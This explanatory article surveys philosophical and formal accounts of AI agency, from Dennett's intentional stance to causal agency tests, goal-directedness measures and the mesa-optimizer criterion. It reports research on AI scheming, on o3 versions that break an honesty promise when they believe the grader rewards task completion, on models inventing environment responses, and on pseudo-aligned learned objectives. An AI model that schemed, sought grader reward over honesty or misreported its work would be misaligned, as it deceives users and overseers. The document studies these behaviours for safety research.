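# Defending agent-level descriptions of AI: the intentional stance and formal definitions of agency

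## The homunculus objection and Dennett's intentional stance

An agent-level description of an AI system describes it in terms of goals, beliefs, plans or choices. Two examples are "the chess program wants to get its queen out early" and the claim that a language model plans its answer before writing it. The standard objection is that such descriptions explain nothing, because they put an imaginary little person, a homunculus, inside the machine, and the homunculus's wanting and planning need explaining as much as the machine's behaviour did.

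The dispute matters in AI safety because many arguments about dangerous AI start from the possibility that a trained system will pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Those arguments depend on it being meaningful to say that an AI system has goals. Some defenders of agent-level descriptions treat them as a method of prediction and judge them by their results. Others have devised causal tests for agency, looked inside the system for a search among options, or tried to prove that training for performance produces agent-like structure. The oldest defence comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

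### The homunculus fallacy

The homunculus fallacy is explaining a system's ability by an inner part that has the same ability. Suppose someone explains human vision by saying that the eye projects a picture onto a screen in the brain, where an inner viewer looks at it. Either that viewer contains another viewer, and so on without end, or the explanation stops at a viewer whose ability to see is unexplained. Explaining a robot's planning by a planning module has the same problem if all one can say about the module is that it plans.

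Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described this regress as a "loan of intelligence". A theorist who calls some event in the brain a signal or a command assumes that something else in the brain can read or obey it. The theorist still has to find these readers and analyse them away. Until then, the theory contains unexplained stand-ins for a person.

In a 1971 essay on the homunculus fallacy, Anthony Kenny objected instead to describing a part of a human being, such as the brain, in words that make sense only of the whole human being. In 2003 Max Bennett and Peter Hacker accused neuroscience of this mistake, which they called the mereological fallacy (mereology is the theory of parts and wholes). They hold that people, not brains, believe and decide. Explaining how the inner part works ends the regress but doesn't answer this objection, which is about what the words mean. For AI, the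 corresponding mistake would be to say that one layer of a neural network wants something, when only the running system does anything that could count as wanting.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

The objection entered the debate about AI risk in different terms. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues against the idea that future AI systems are likely to scheme, that is, to feign good behaviour while pursuing an ulterior goal. Part of its case is a rejection of goal realism, the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental and behaviour follows from them. The paper instead defends goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals only sorts patterns of behaviour. On this view, a trained network learns rules of thumb that different contexts activate, and people may or may not find it useful to summarise these as a goal. Belrose and Pope argue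 that goal realism leads only to unfalsifiable speculation about an "inner actress" with alien motivations.

Both forms of the charge are recognisable in Belrose and Pope, though they do not use the word homunculus. The inner actress is an agent inside the agent. They also object that calling some component of a network an "objective" invites readers to project wanting onto it, which comes close to Kenny's complaint about parts. Their supporting examples, a hospital planner and a separable "goal slot", concern systems that search internally. The philosopher Christian List uses the word when discussing AI, in order to dismiss the idea. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he grants that AI systems would be unlikely candidates for free will if it required an inner homunculus, and adds that humans would be too.

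Belrose and Pope also argue against the idea of goals with sharply defined contents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where most small black dots are flies, the frog catches just as many flies with either aim, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, instead blame the assumption that the frog has a perfectly precise inner aim. Selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for networks.

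The frog example is evidence against perfectly precise aims, but it doesn't settle what the frog does when dots and flies no longer coincide. The practical question for a trained network is similar. We need to know what it does in an unfamiliar situation, where things that coincided in training may no longer do so. Belrose and Pope list this as an open question.

### One chess program, three stances

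Dennett's defence starts with the problem of predicting a chess computer's next move. His 1971 paper describes three ways an opponent could do this.

From the physical stance, one predicts the machine's move by applying the laws of nature to its actual physical state and tracing the input energy through the circuits. This would work in principle, but the number of variables makes it hopeless. In practice, people take the physical stance towards a computer mostly when something has gone wrong, such as when they predict that it won't do anything because it isn't plugged in.

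From the design stance, the predictor ignores the physics and assumes that each part works as designed, so the prediction fails if the machine malfunctions. Someone who has a chess program could predict its move by following its instructions step by step. The parts can be described at different levels, from strategy-generators and consequence-testers down to multipliers and dividers, and then to transistors and switches. Dennett wrote that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

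The remaining option is the intentional stance. The predictor works out what goals the machine has (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), what the rules allow and what information the machine has about the position, and then asks which move would be most rational. Dennett (1981) gives the general method in *True Believers*. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

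Predicting a program's moves from the intentional stance is risky. The prediction fails wherever the program has a weakness that a good player would not have, and a predictor who plays worse than the machine may be unable to find the best move. The method usually rules out some moves without identifying a single one. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says that in chess it can usually eliminate about ninety per cent of the legal moves. He did not mind if people preferred to speak of information stores and goal specifications instead of beliefs and desires, since the calculation is the same. The stances are also compatible, so the same person can take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

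### Replies to the part-whole charge and the regress

The part-whole charge does not apply to descriptions of this kind, because they ascribe the desire to win to the whole chess program, not to a part of it. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, calls such theories of mind shallow. They treat a belief as a disposition of the whole system, comparable to a character trait like conscientiousness. Because they make no specific claim about the belief's internal basis, they leave no room for an inner person. Deep theories identify a belief with an internal state that represents the world and feeds into reasoning, but even they need not posit an inner person. List similarly ascribes free will to the whole AI system, not to the computer that runs it, just as one ascribes it to a human being and not to the brain.

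With language models, it takes some care to say what counts as the whole system. Frankish takes this to be a physical copy of the model, but says there may be a case for counting each chat session as a separate agent. This reply does not support a researcher's claim that one circuit inside a network wants to deceive people.

Dennett answers the regress by arguing that inner agents do no harm if each is simpler than the whole and the last ones are mere mechanism. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he described the designers of AI programs as doing this: they divide an intelligent task among subsystems with narrower jobs, divide those jobs again, and continue until a simple machine can do what is left. In the chess program, a consequence-tester has less chess knowledge than the whole program, a multiplier has none, and a switch cannot multiply. The regress ends because no part has the ability that it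 helps to explain.

The programmer of a hand-written chess program wrote its parts, so this breakdown already exists. A neural network's parts develop in training, and until researchers identify them, agent-level descriptions of the network assume an intelligence that nobody has explained. Dennett accepted this limit, writing that intentional theory is "vacuous as psychology" because it presupposes rationality and does not explain it. So the critics are right that "it wanted to win" doesn't explain how a chess program manages to win, but the description does help people predict its next move.

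### Lecterns, thermostats and lookup tables

A test is useless if every object passes it, and Dennett illustrates this problem with the lectern in a lecture room. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. The description doesn't qualify because it adds no predictive power.

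Dennett counts a thermostat as a believer, though one with very few beliefs. At most, it believes that some A is too F. Its beliefs aren't specifically about heat or boilers, because the same device would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to other instruments. If it also had a camera that could recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would suit fewer other jobs, and its states would come to be about a particular room and its temperature. Dennett finds no point in this progression at which real belief begins.

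*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that describing a system in terms of goals is justified when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no one chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. A simple thermostat fails this condition because the same mechanism closes its switch every time.

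Another worry is that predictive power depends on who is predicting. Robert Nozick suggested to Dennett that Martians with superhuman knowledge of physics might predict every human movement from the particles alone, without needing to attribute beliefs to humans, which raises the question of whether humans would then have any. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. They might foresee the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares of General Motors, and still not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

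*Real Patterns* makes this idea of an objective pattern precise. Suppose a frame contains 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot, which Dennett calls the "bit map", takes 900 bits. If the frame shows regular black bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message can describe it as ten rows of ninety, with ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, followed by a list of exceptions. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone ever finds it. For many purposes, one can drop the list of exceptions and report only "bars with 25% noise". Beliefs and desires describe behaviour in this way, much more briefly than the physics does and with some tolerance for error. This shorter description is still available however good the Martians are at physics.

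Ned Block's paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains a harder case. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some fixed length and simply looks up the next line. It converses like an intelligent person but does no reasoning, and Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own. Yet someone using the intentional stance could predict its replies as accurately as a person's.

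Dennett's discussion of combinatorial explosion gives part of an answer. If each turn of a conversation allowed only 100 different remarks, a table covering twenty turns would need 10<sup>40</sup> entries. No system of feasible size could work that way, so a compact system with the same range must rely on general principles. The table is therefore not a practical worry for AI, but this doesn't answer Block's point about what intelligence is. Anyone who strictly follows Dennett's 1981 paper, which holds that predictable behaviour is all there is to being a believer, has to accept that the table believes things. The table also shows that Dennett was right to concede, ten years before Block's paper, that a successful intentional prediction neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of the system's design. Good predictions based on a network's "goals" don't show whether it plans,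 follows rules of thumb or recalls stored answers.

### Training as the designer

The chess example leaves out another way to describe neural networks, which is to take the design stance and treat training as the designer. Nobody designs a network's inner workings, but training shapes them, much as natural selection shapes an organism. For an image classifier, this description is clearly better than the intentional stance. Training shaped the classifier to sort pictures, and saying that it also wants to sort them would not improve any prediction.

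According to Frankish, the design stance lets us predict that a chatbot will give appropriate replies, but not which ones. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 a series of questions about the novelist Balzac. The model answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he was not in Rome that day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that an admirer called Sally who wanted to see the town should go there. We can predict the gist of all these answers by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. On another trial, the model said the wedding was in Paris, so the pattern doesn't always hold. Even if we try to predict answers from training alone, by asking how text of this kind usually continues, the practical way to find out for a new question is to consider what an informed and cooperative speaker would say, which means taking the intentional stance again.

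Frankish finds grounds for attributing millions of beliefs to a language model but only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player produces replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. He applies a rule of parsimony, attributing nothing richer than prediction requires. A model has no needs that informing or comforting someone would satisfy. Humans warrant a longer list of desires because their speech is connected with much non-linguistic behaviour. By that reasoning, there could be grounds for attributing more desires to a language model that also operates software and works at a task over many steps than to the chatbot Frankish questioned.

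The two stances also support each other. Dennett expected animals to be rational because natural selection had designed them well. Belrose and Pope reason similarly about training. If the training data show behaviour that people would describe as pursuing a goal, and the network models those data well, its policy (the rule that maps its observations to actions) will usually fit the same description.

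### Which side Dennett is on

Belrose and Pope count Dennett among the goal reductionists. *True Believers* gives good support for this, since it says that a system has a belief if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief, and that nothing more is required. When two interpretations predict equally well, Dennett denies that there is a hidden fact about which one is right.

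But Dennett also called his position a mild realism, and the patterns he had in mind are objective. He was not a behaviourist like B. F. Skinner, who wanted to do without beliefs and desires altogether. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose, and someone then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only bodily movements, it would jab its nose into empty air. Dennett expected it to take a fifth step, because it wants the food. He also expected science to find inner mechanisms behind such behaviour, and thought it likely, though not obvious, that some of them would roughly match the beliefs people attribute. The intentional stance therefore permits saying that a system is pursuing a goal, as a claim about a real pattern, but it doesn't support attributing a goal that is unconnected to anything the system would do.

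This excludes less than Belrose and Pope need. In a footnote they argue that goals supervene on behaviour, meaning that an agent's goal cannot change without a change in its behaviour in some possible scenario. A scheming AI meets that condition because it would behave badly once it could get away with it, even though testers have so far seen it only behave well.

In the same footnote, Belrose and Pope also consider the objection that a reductionist could equally reduce goals to internal mechanism instead of behaviour. They reply that supervenience suggests behaviour is the lower level, and that goals may not depend on neural states alone, since a change in outside circumstances can change a goal. The second point is fair, but the first proves too much. What a system would do in each scenario depends on its mechanism, so by the same reasoning mechanism is at a still lower level, and reductionism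 alone does not favour behaviour over mechanism.

### From useful description to real agency

List argues for a stronger conclusion than Dennett's. For Dennett, being predictable from the intentional stance is what makes something an intentional system. List treats explanatory success as evidence of agency, not as its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not what makes them able to. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much. Likewise, if the best explanation of an AI system treats it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one, especially if no other explanation works. A lower-level account in terms of algorithms does not refute this, just as neuroscience does not refute the statement that people vote for the parties they prefer.

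List applies the test more strictly than Dennett does. Thermostats fail it, and so do chess computers, because they can be described as devices that map each position to the next by a fixed rule, with no mention of choice. List concedes in a footnote that the rule may be definable only through the program's objective function, in which case the description still relies on the language of choice. He leaves open whether any current AI system has free will.

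The comparison with gravity is weaker when it depends on which explanations are feasible for us. List allows that an AI system might count as an agent if its complexity made other explanations practically infeasible. But better tools for reading neural networks could make a mechanical explanation feasible next year without any change in the system. The evidence for agency is firmer where the agent-level description captures a pattern that even a complete mechanical account would not unify, as with the stockbroker's order.

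Predictive success so far is also a poor guide to behaviour in new conditions. Dennett gives the example of an alarm clock, whose behaviour anyone can predict from its design unless it has been filled with liquid helium. An account of a model's goals that fits its ordinary behaviour may fail in the same way, and arguments about AI risk mostly concern circumstances that have not yet arisen. Extending the account to those circumstances requires some knowledge of what produces the behaviour. Researchers can look for causal control, one of List's conditions for free will. A goal state meets this condition if the system would not have acted as it did without that state, and would act the same way in similar circumstances with it. Experimenters can check both parts by altering the state and observing the system's behaviour. Researchers have since based formal measures of agency on such interventions,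 as well as on Dennett's comparison of predictions.

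## Testing for agency by prediction and causal experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This distinguishes agents from systems that produce useful outcomes by accident. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a plug can, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

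### The mouse on the ice

The definition relies on causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables where an arrow from A to B means that changing A, with everything else held fixed, changes B.

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has probability p = 0.75 of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. In the graph, one arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

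The choice, the position and the payoff are object-level variables, which take a value each time the mouse plays. Each has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism variable is the mouse's decision rule for the choice, the slipperiness of the ice, p, for the position, and the placement of the cheese, q, for the payoff.

A mouse that chooses to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.70. It may reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip to the left when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Going left succeeds with probability 0.30. If an experimenter lowers q from 0.9 to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will adapt its decision rule and start going left, because that is now more likely to get it the cheese.

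The mouse has to be able to learn that the odds have changed, because a mechanism intervention is a change to how a variable depends on its causes, made so that the system can adapt to it. Here, the experimenter could use the new odds in every trial and record the mouse's choices only after it has finished learning. Moving the cheese in a single trial after that would not test for agency, because the mouse would have had no chance to adapt.

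### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into two algorithms. Algorithm 1 draws the causal graph. It holds all but two variables fixed, varies one, and draws an arrow if the other changes. It repeats this for every pair of variables, including the mechanisms. For the mouse, it finds that the decision rule changes with both the ice and how the cheese is placed.

These arrows alone don't show what the mouse wants, since it adjusts to the ice only to get the cheese. Algorithm 1 therefore also cuts links in the graph. If the mouse knows that its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. The mouse's response to the placing of the cheese passes this check, because the payoff has no further effects in the model to cut. The algorithm then cuts the link between the mouse's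 choice and its position. If the decision rule now stops responding to the placing of the cheese, the mouse was responding because of what its choice would bring about. An arrow that passes both checks is called terminal.

Algorithm 2 uses the terminal arrows to identify agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism. A variable is a utility, meaning something an agent values for its own sake, if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

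The number of agents in a system can depend on how detailed the model of it is. One example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. A detailed model of this system contains two agents. The critic aims at accurate estimates, so it adapts when the environment starts to respond differently to actions. The actor aims at a high score from the critic, so it adapts only when the critic's estimates change. A coarser model that includes only the action, the resulting state and the reward contains one agent, which aims at reward.

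Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. They reject a third, seemingly reasonable model that treats only the critic as an agent, because an analyst using it would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its environment or its reward.

Such mistakes matter for safety analysis. In 2021 Tom Everitt and four co-authors proposed a content recommender that would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. They argued from a causal graph that such a system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But engineers usually build click models from past data about users. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, that data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and therefore the recommender's policy. So the recommender passes the adaptation test for influence on its users' opinions,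 even though the original graph showed no such influence.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

The thermostat, which Dennett counted as a believer, fails the adaptation test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But a designer who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

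Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that most reinforcement-learning policies are not agents on their own. A policy is frozen when training ends, so it won't adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. Retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy, so the policy together with its training is an agent. They regard this as an insight about simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

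This is awkward for AI safety, which is usually concerned with the trained system that a company deploys. But the verdict holds only if the frozen policy cannot receive information about the change. Humans pass the test easily, partly because we can tell them what has changed. A language model can also read in its prompt that two commands have swapped effects, and may then use them correctly without retraining. By the same reasoning, it could pass the test with its weights frozen.

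### What the modeller has to supply

The algorithms' results depend on which variables someone chooses to include in the model. If the model leaves out what an agent really values, the algorithms label the immediate causes of that thing as the agent's goals. For example, if the model left out the cheese, the mouse would appear to value being on the right-hand square for its own sake.

The algorithms can also find agents where there are none. Kenton and colleagues need strong assumptions to rule out these false positives. Agents must respond optimally to every intervention and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. Experimenters must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like. The proof also assumes that only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences, which is close to what the test is meant to establish. The proof therefore shows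 that the algorithms apply the adaptation criterion correctly, but not that it is the right criterion for agency.

Agents that share a goal are also a problem for Algorithm 2. In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it does not observe directly. Because the robot and the human have the same utility, the algorithm merges them into a single agent.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, raise a more basic objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the placing of the cheese as either a mechanism or an ordinary variable, and the algorithms find an agent only in the graph with mechanisms. They also object that the test gives only a yes or a no and is hard to run in practice. Their own proposal returns to Dennett's idea that goals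 are justified by the predictions they support, and measures how well a goal predicts behaviour.

### Agents or devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) is an earlier attempt to quantify Dennett's comparison of predictions. It uses Bayes' rule to compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. Either the system is a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or it is an agent, which pursues a goal with occasional errors. The method starts with even odds, calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each explanation, averaging over many possible rules or goals, and then updates the odds.

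They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation was that the triangle chose each move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it, and the agent explanation was that it was heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The agent explanation still fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The device explanation fit better when the triangle turned at every wall, even though an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid walls.

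Whether something is classified as an agent depends on which explanations the observer considers. On one path, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then went to another. The calculation classified the triangle as an agent if changes of goal were allowed, and as a device otherwise. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

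Their approach and the adaptation test can give sharply different results. They give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, a part of the Go program that can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, so their approach strongly favors taking the intentional stance toward it. But the network is a frozen policy, which Kenton and colleagues would not usually count as an agent on its own.

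Kenton and colleagues have two objections to this approach. When a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short for mentioning a goal to shorten it. Because the method uses only a system's actual behaviour, it may also classify an accidentally optimal system, such as the rock in the pipe, as an agent.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

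The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. A utility function, which gives each outcome a score, represents the goal. For every average score that some policy could achieve, one finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent pursuit of the goal at every level of competence, with no further assumptions about the system. One then picks the policy that best predicts what the system does. For a single decision among n options, the measure is

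MEG = max<sub>m</sub> E[ln m(action | observation)] − ln(1/n)

where m ranges over those policies and E is the average over the system's own behaviour. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms before choosing the best m.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese and 0.2 to going away. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott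 and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

If the goal is unknown, one can calculate MEG for a set of utility functions and take the highest value. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small grid world where the aim is to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. Enlarging the region made the task easier, and an optimal policy's MEG for the official goal fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, because success is weaker evidence of aiming at a goal when many policies succeed. But MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

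MEG avoids the problem with short behaviours, since it gives a meaningful score to a single choice between left and right. It still has the problem with accidents, because a mouse that always happens to go the right way gets the same score as one that would adapt if the cheese moved. A score also applies only to the situations in which it was measured, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions may solve this, which would combine MEG with the adaptation test.

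The choice of variables matters here too. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation has the maximum score towards its own actions, provided the set of utility functions is rich enough, so measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes would be uninformative. In a related result, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best way to pursue some goal in some environment, and usually many such goals. They doubt that one can separate agents from non-agents in principle by asking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for something. Their paper is part of a research programme on "as-if" agency, which studies what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent.

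### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They hold that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Several of their arguments are variations on the mouse example.

If there is no cheese in the grid, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. MEG includes such a qualification, since it is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then both the highest and the lowest possible score, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed. But MacDermott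 and colleagues present MEG as a measure of the evidence for a goal, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness. An empty grid provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, so testing this requires putting cheese in the grid. Rajcic and Søgaard class the problem as a technical one that would be easy to address.

Their argument about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, may want to eat it now or store it, or may just want to stop being hungry. One can always add another detail to the description of the goal. Experiments can settle some of these questions, for instance by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal. Where no experiment could distinguish two goals, a follower of Dennett would say that there is no hidden fact about which one the mouse has. But no finite series of experiments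 covers every possible distinction, so researchers have to decide which ones matter. Their choice of variables, range of goals and situations is not objective. Once they have fixed these, MEG is objective in the sense that any two researchers who calculate it correctly will get the same number.

In another example, two mice look for the same cheese, and each can watch the other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy depends on the other's, which the single-agent graphs behind MEG cannot represent. Game theory can, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions and require assumptions about what each mouse knows. The example shows that measurement can be impractical, but as Rajcic and Søgaard accept, failing to measure something is not evidence that it is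 absent. The graphs in *Discovering Agents* do allow decision rules to depend on each other, although Algorithm 2 would merge the two mice if they shared a single utility.

### Tests on language models

Poor performance can come from a lack of ability or a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

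goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly.

In one task, a model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Each measurement of a block's height is noisy, but the model can measure as often as it likes. The researchers separately tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build with estimates that accurate, and compared the result with the heights of the towers it actually built.

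Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The models ranked roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a property of the model and not only of the task. Urging one model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

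Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the results leave out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses. A low score may also reflect a competing goal, such as a trained tendency to keep answers short. The test measures effort towards a goal stated in the prompt, so it can't detect a goal that nobody gave the model. A model with such a goal may also behave well because doing so is useful to it, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines models' internal representations as well as their behaviour.

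Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models had learned the unintended goal of doing what their grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training, will reward, instead of what their developers or users want. Both goals lead to the same behaviour when the grader rewards what was intended, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

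The two beliefs have to conflict because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers taught the beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its prompt may suspect a test. To check the method, they applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

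They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also sided more with the grader on average in tests of coding style, though the trend varied between tests.

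One can read this as a version of the adaptation test, because the experimenters changed what the model believed its actions would lead to, and its behaviour changed accordingly. Højmark and colleagues, though, present their method as a measure of reward-seeking in particular kinds of task, not as a test of agency. They also altered the model's beliefs through further training, whereas Kenton and colleagues change the world and let the system adapt.

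The experiment doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. The cutting test from *Discovering Agents* suggests a way to tell them apart. Experimenters could teach the model that the grader's verdict no longer has further consequences, then see whether the model still does what the grader rewards.

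## Agency as internal search: the mesa-optimizer criterion

Prediction tests and causal experiments assess agency by what a system does. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed a criterion based on the algorithm the system runs. They call a system an optimizer if it searches a set of options for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside the system.

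The search space is the set of options, which can be outputs, plans, strategies or whole policies. The search process finds options and compares them. The objective is whatever the system uses to score them. A car's route planner meets the definition because it finds and compares many routes, and contains a formula that scores each one by travel time.

A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't consider options or score them. Its designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in. Most image classifiers are like the bottle cap. Training searches through possible network weights for ones that produce few errors, but the finished classifier does not normally search for anything.

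Training is therefore also an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer. If training produces a network that itself searches, they call that network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

This criterion sometimes gives different results from the earlier tests. AlphaGo's policy network counts as an agent under Orseau and colleagues' method, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search. A frozen policy that searches is a mesa-optimizer, even if it fails Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test.

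### Three objectives in one maze

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong with a system trained to find its way through mazes. The base objective, which training uses to select the system, gives 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training are red, so a system that aims for anything red scores as well as one that aims for doors.

Suppose the developers then put the system in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors. It may go to the blue door, go to a red object, or get lost. If it searches for routes to red objects and follows the best one, reaching something red is its mesa-objective, the objective it uses in its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective in training but not elsewhere. They define the inner alignment problem as the task of making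 the two objectives match.

A system's behavioural objective is the objective its behaviour appears to optimize. More formally, it is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring rewards from behaviour. A network that had only learned the rule "turn towards red" would also have a behavioural objective of reaching red things, but it would have no mesa-objective, because it does not compare routes.

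Every system trivially has a behavioural objective, since even a bottle cap is perfect at behaving like a bottle cap. McGregor and colleagues proved that the same difficulty arises for deterministic behaviour in general. The mesa-objective avoids it by being a fact about the system's workings, but this also means that nobody can establish a mesa-objective by watching the system.

### How the criterion answers the homunculus charge

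Searching and scoring are mechanical operations that simple routines can carry out, as in Dennett's chess program. Calling a system an optimizer describes how such routines produce good choices. Unlike the intentional stance, this description doesn't assume that the system is rational.

The charge of confusing part with whole also fails. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for the neural network itself, when that network implements an optimization process, and they warn readers that the term does not mean a subsystem or a subagent. They also dropped an older term, "optimization daemon", partly because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations.

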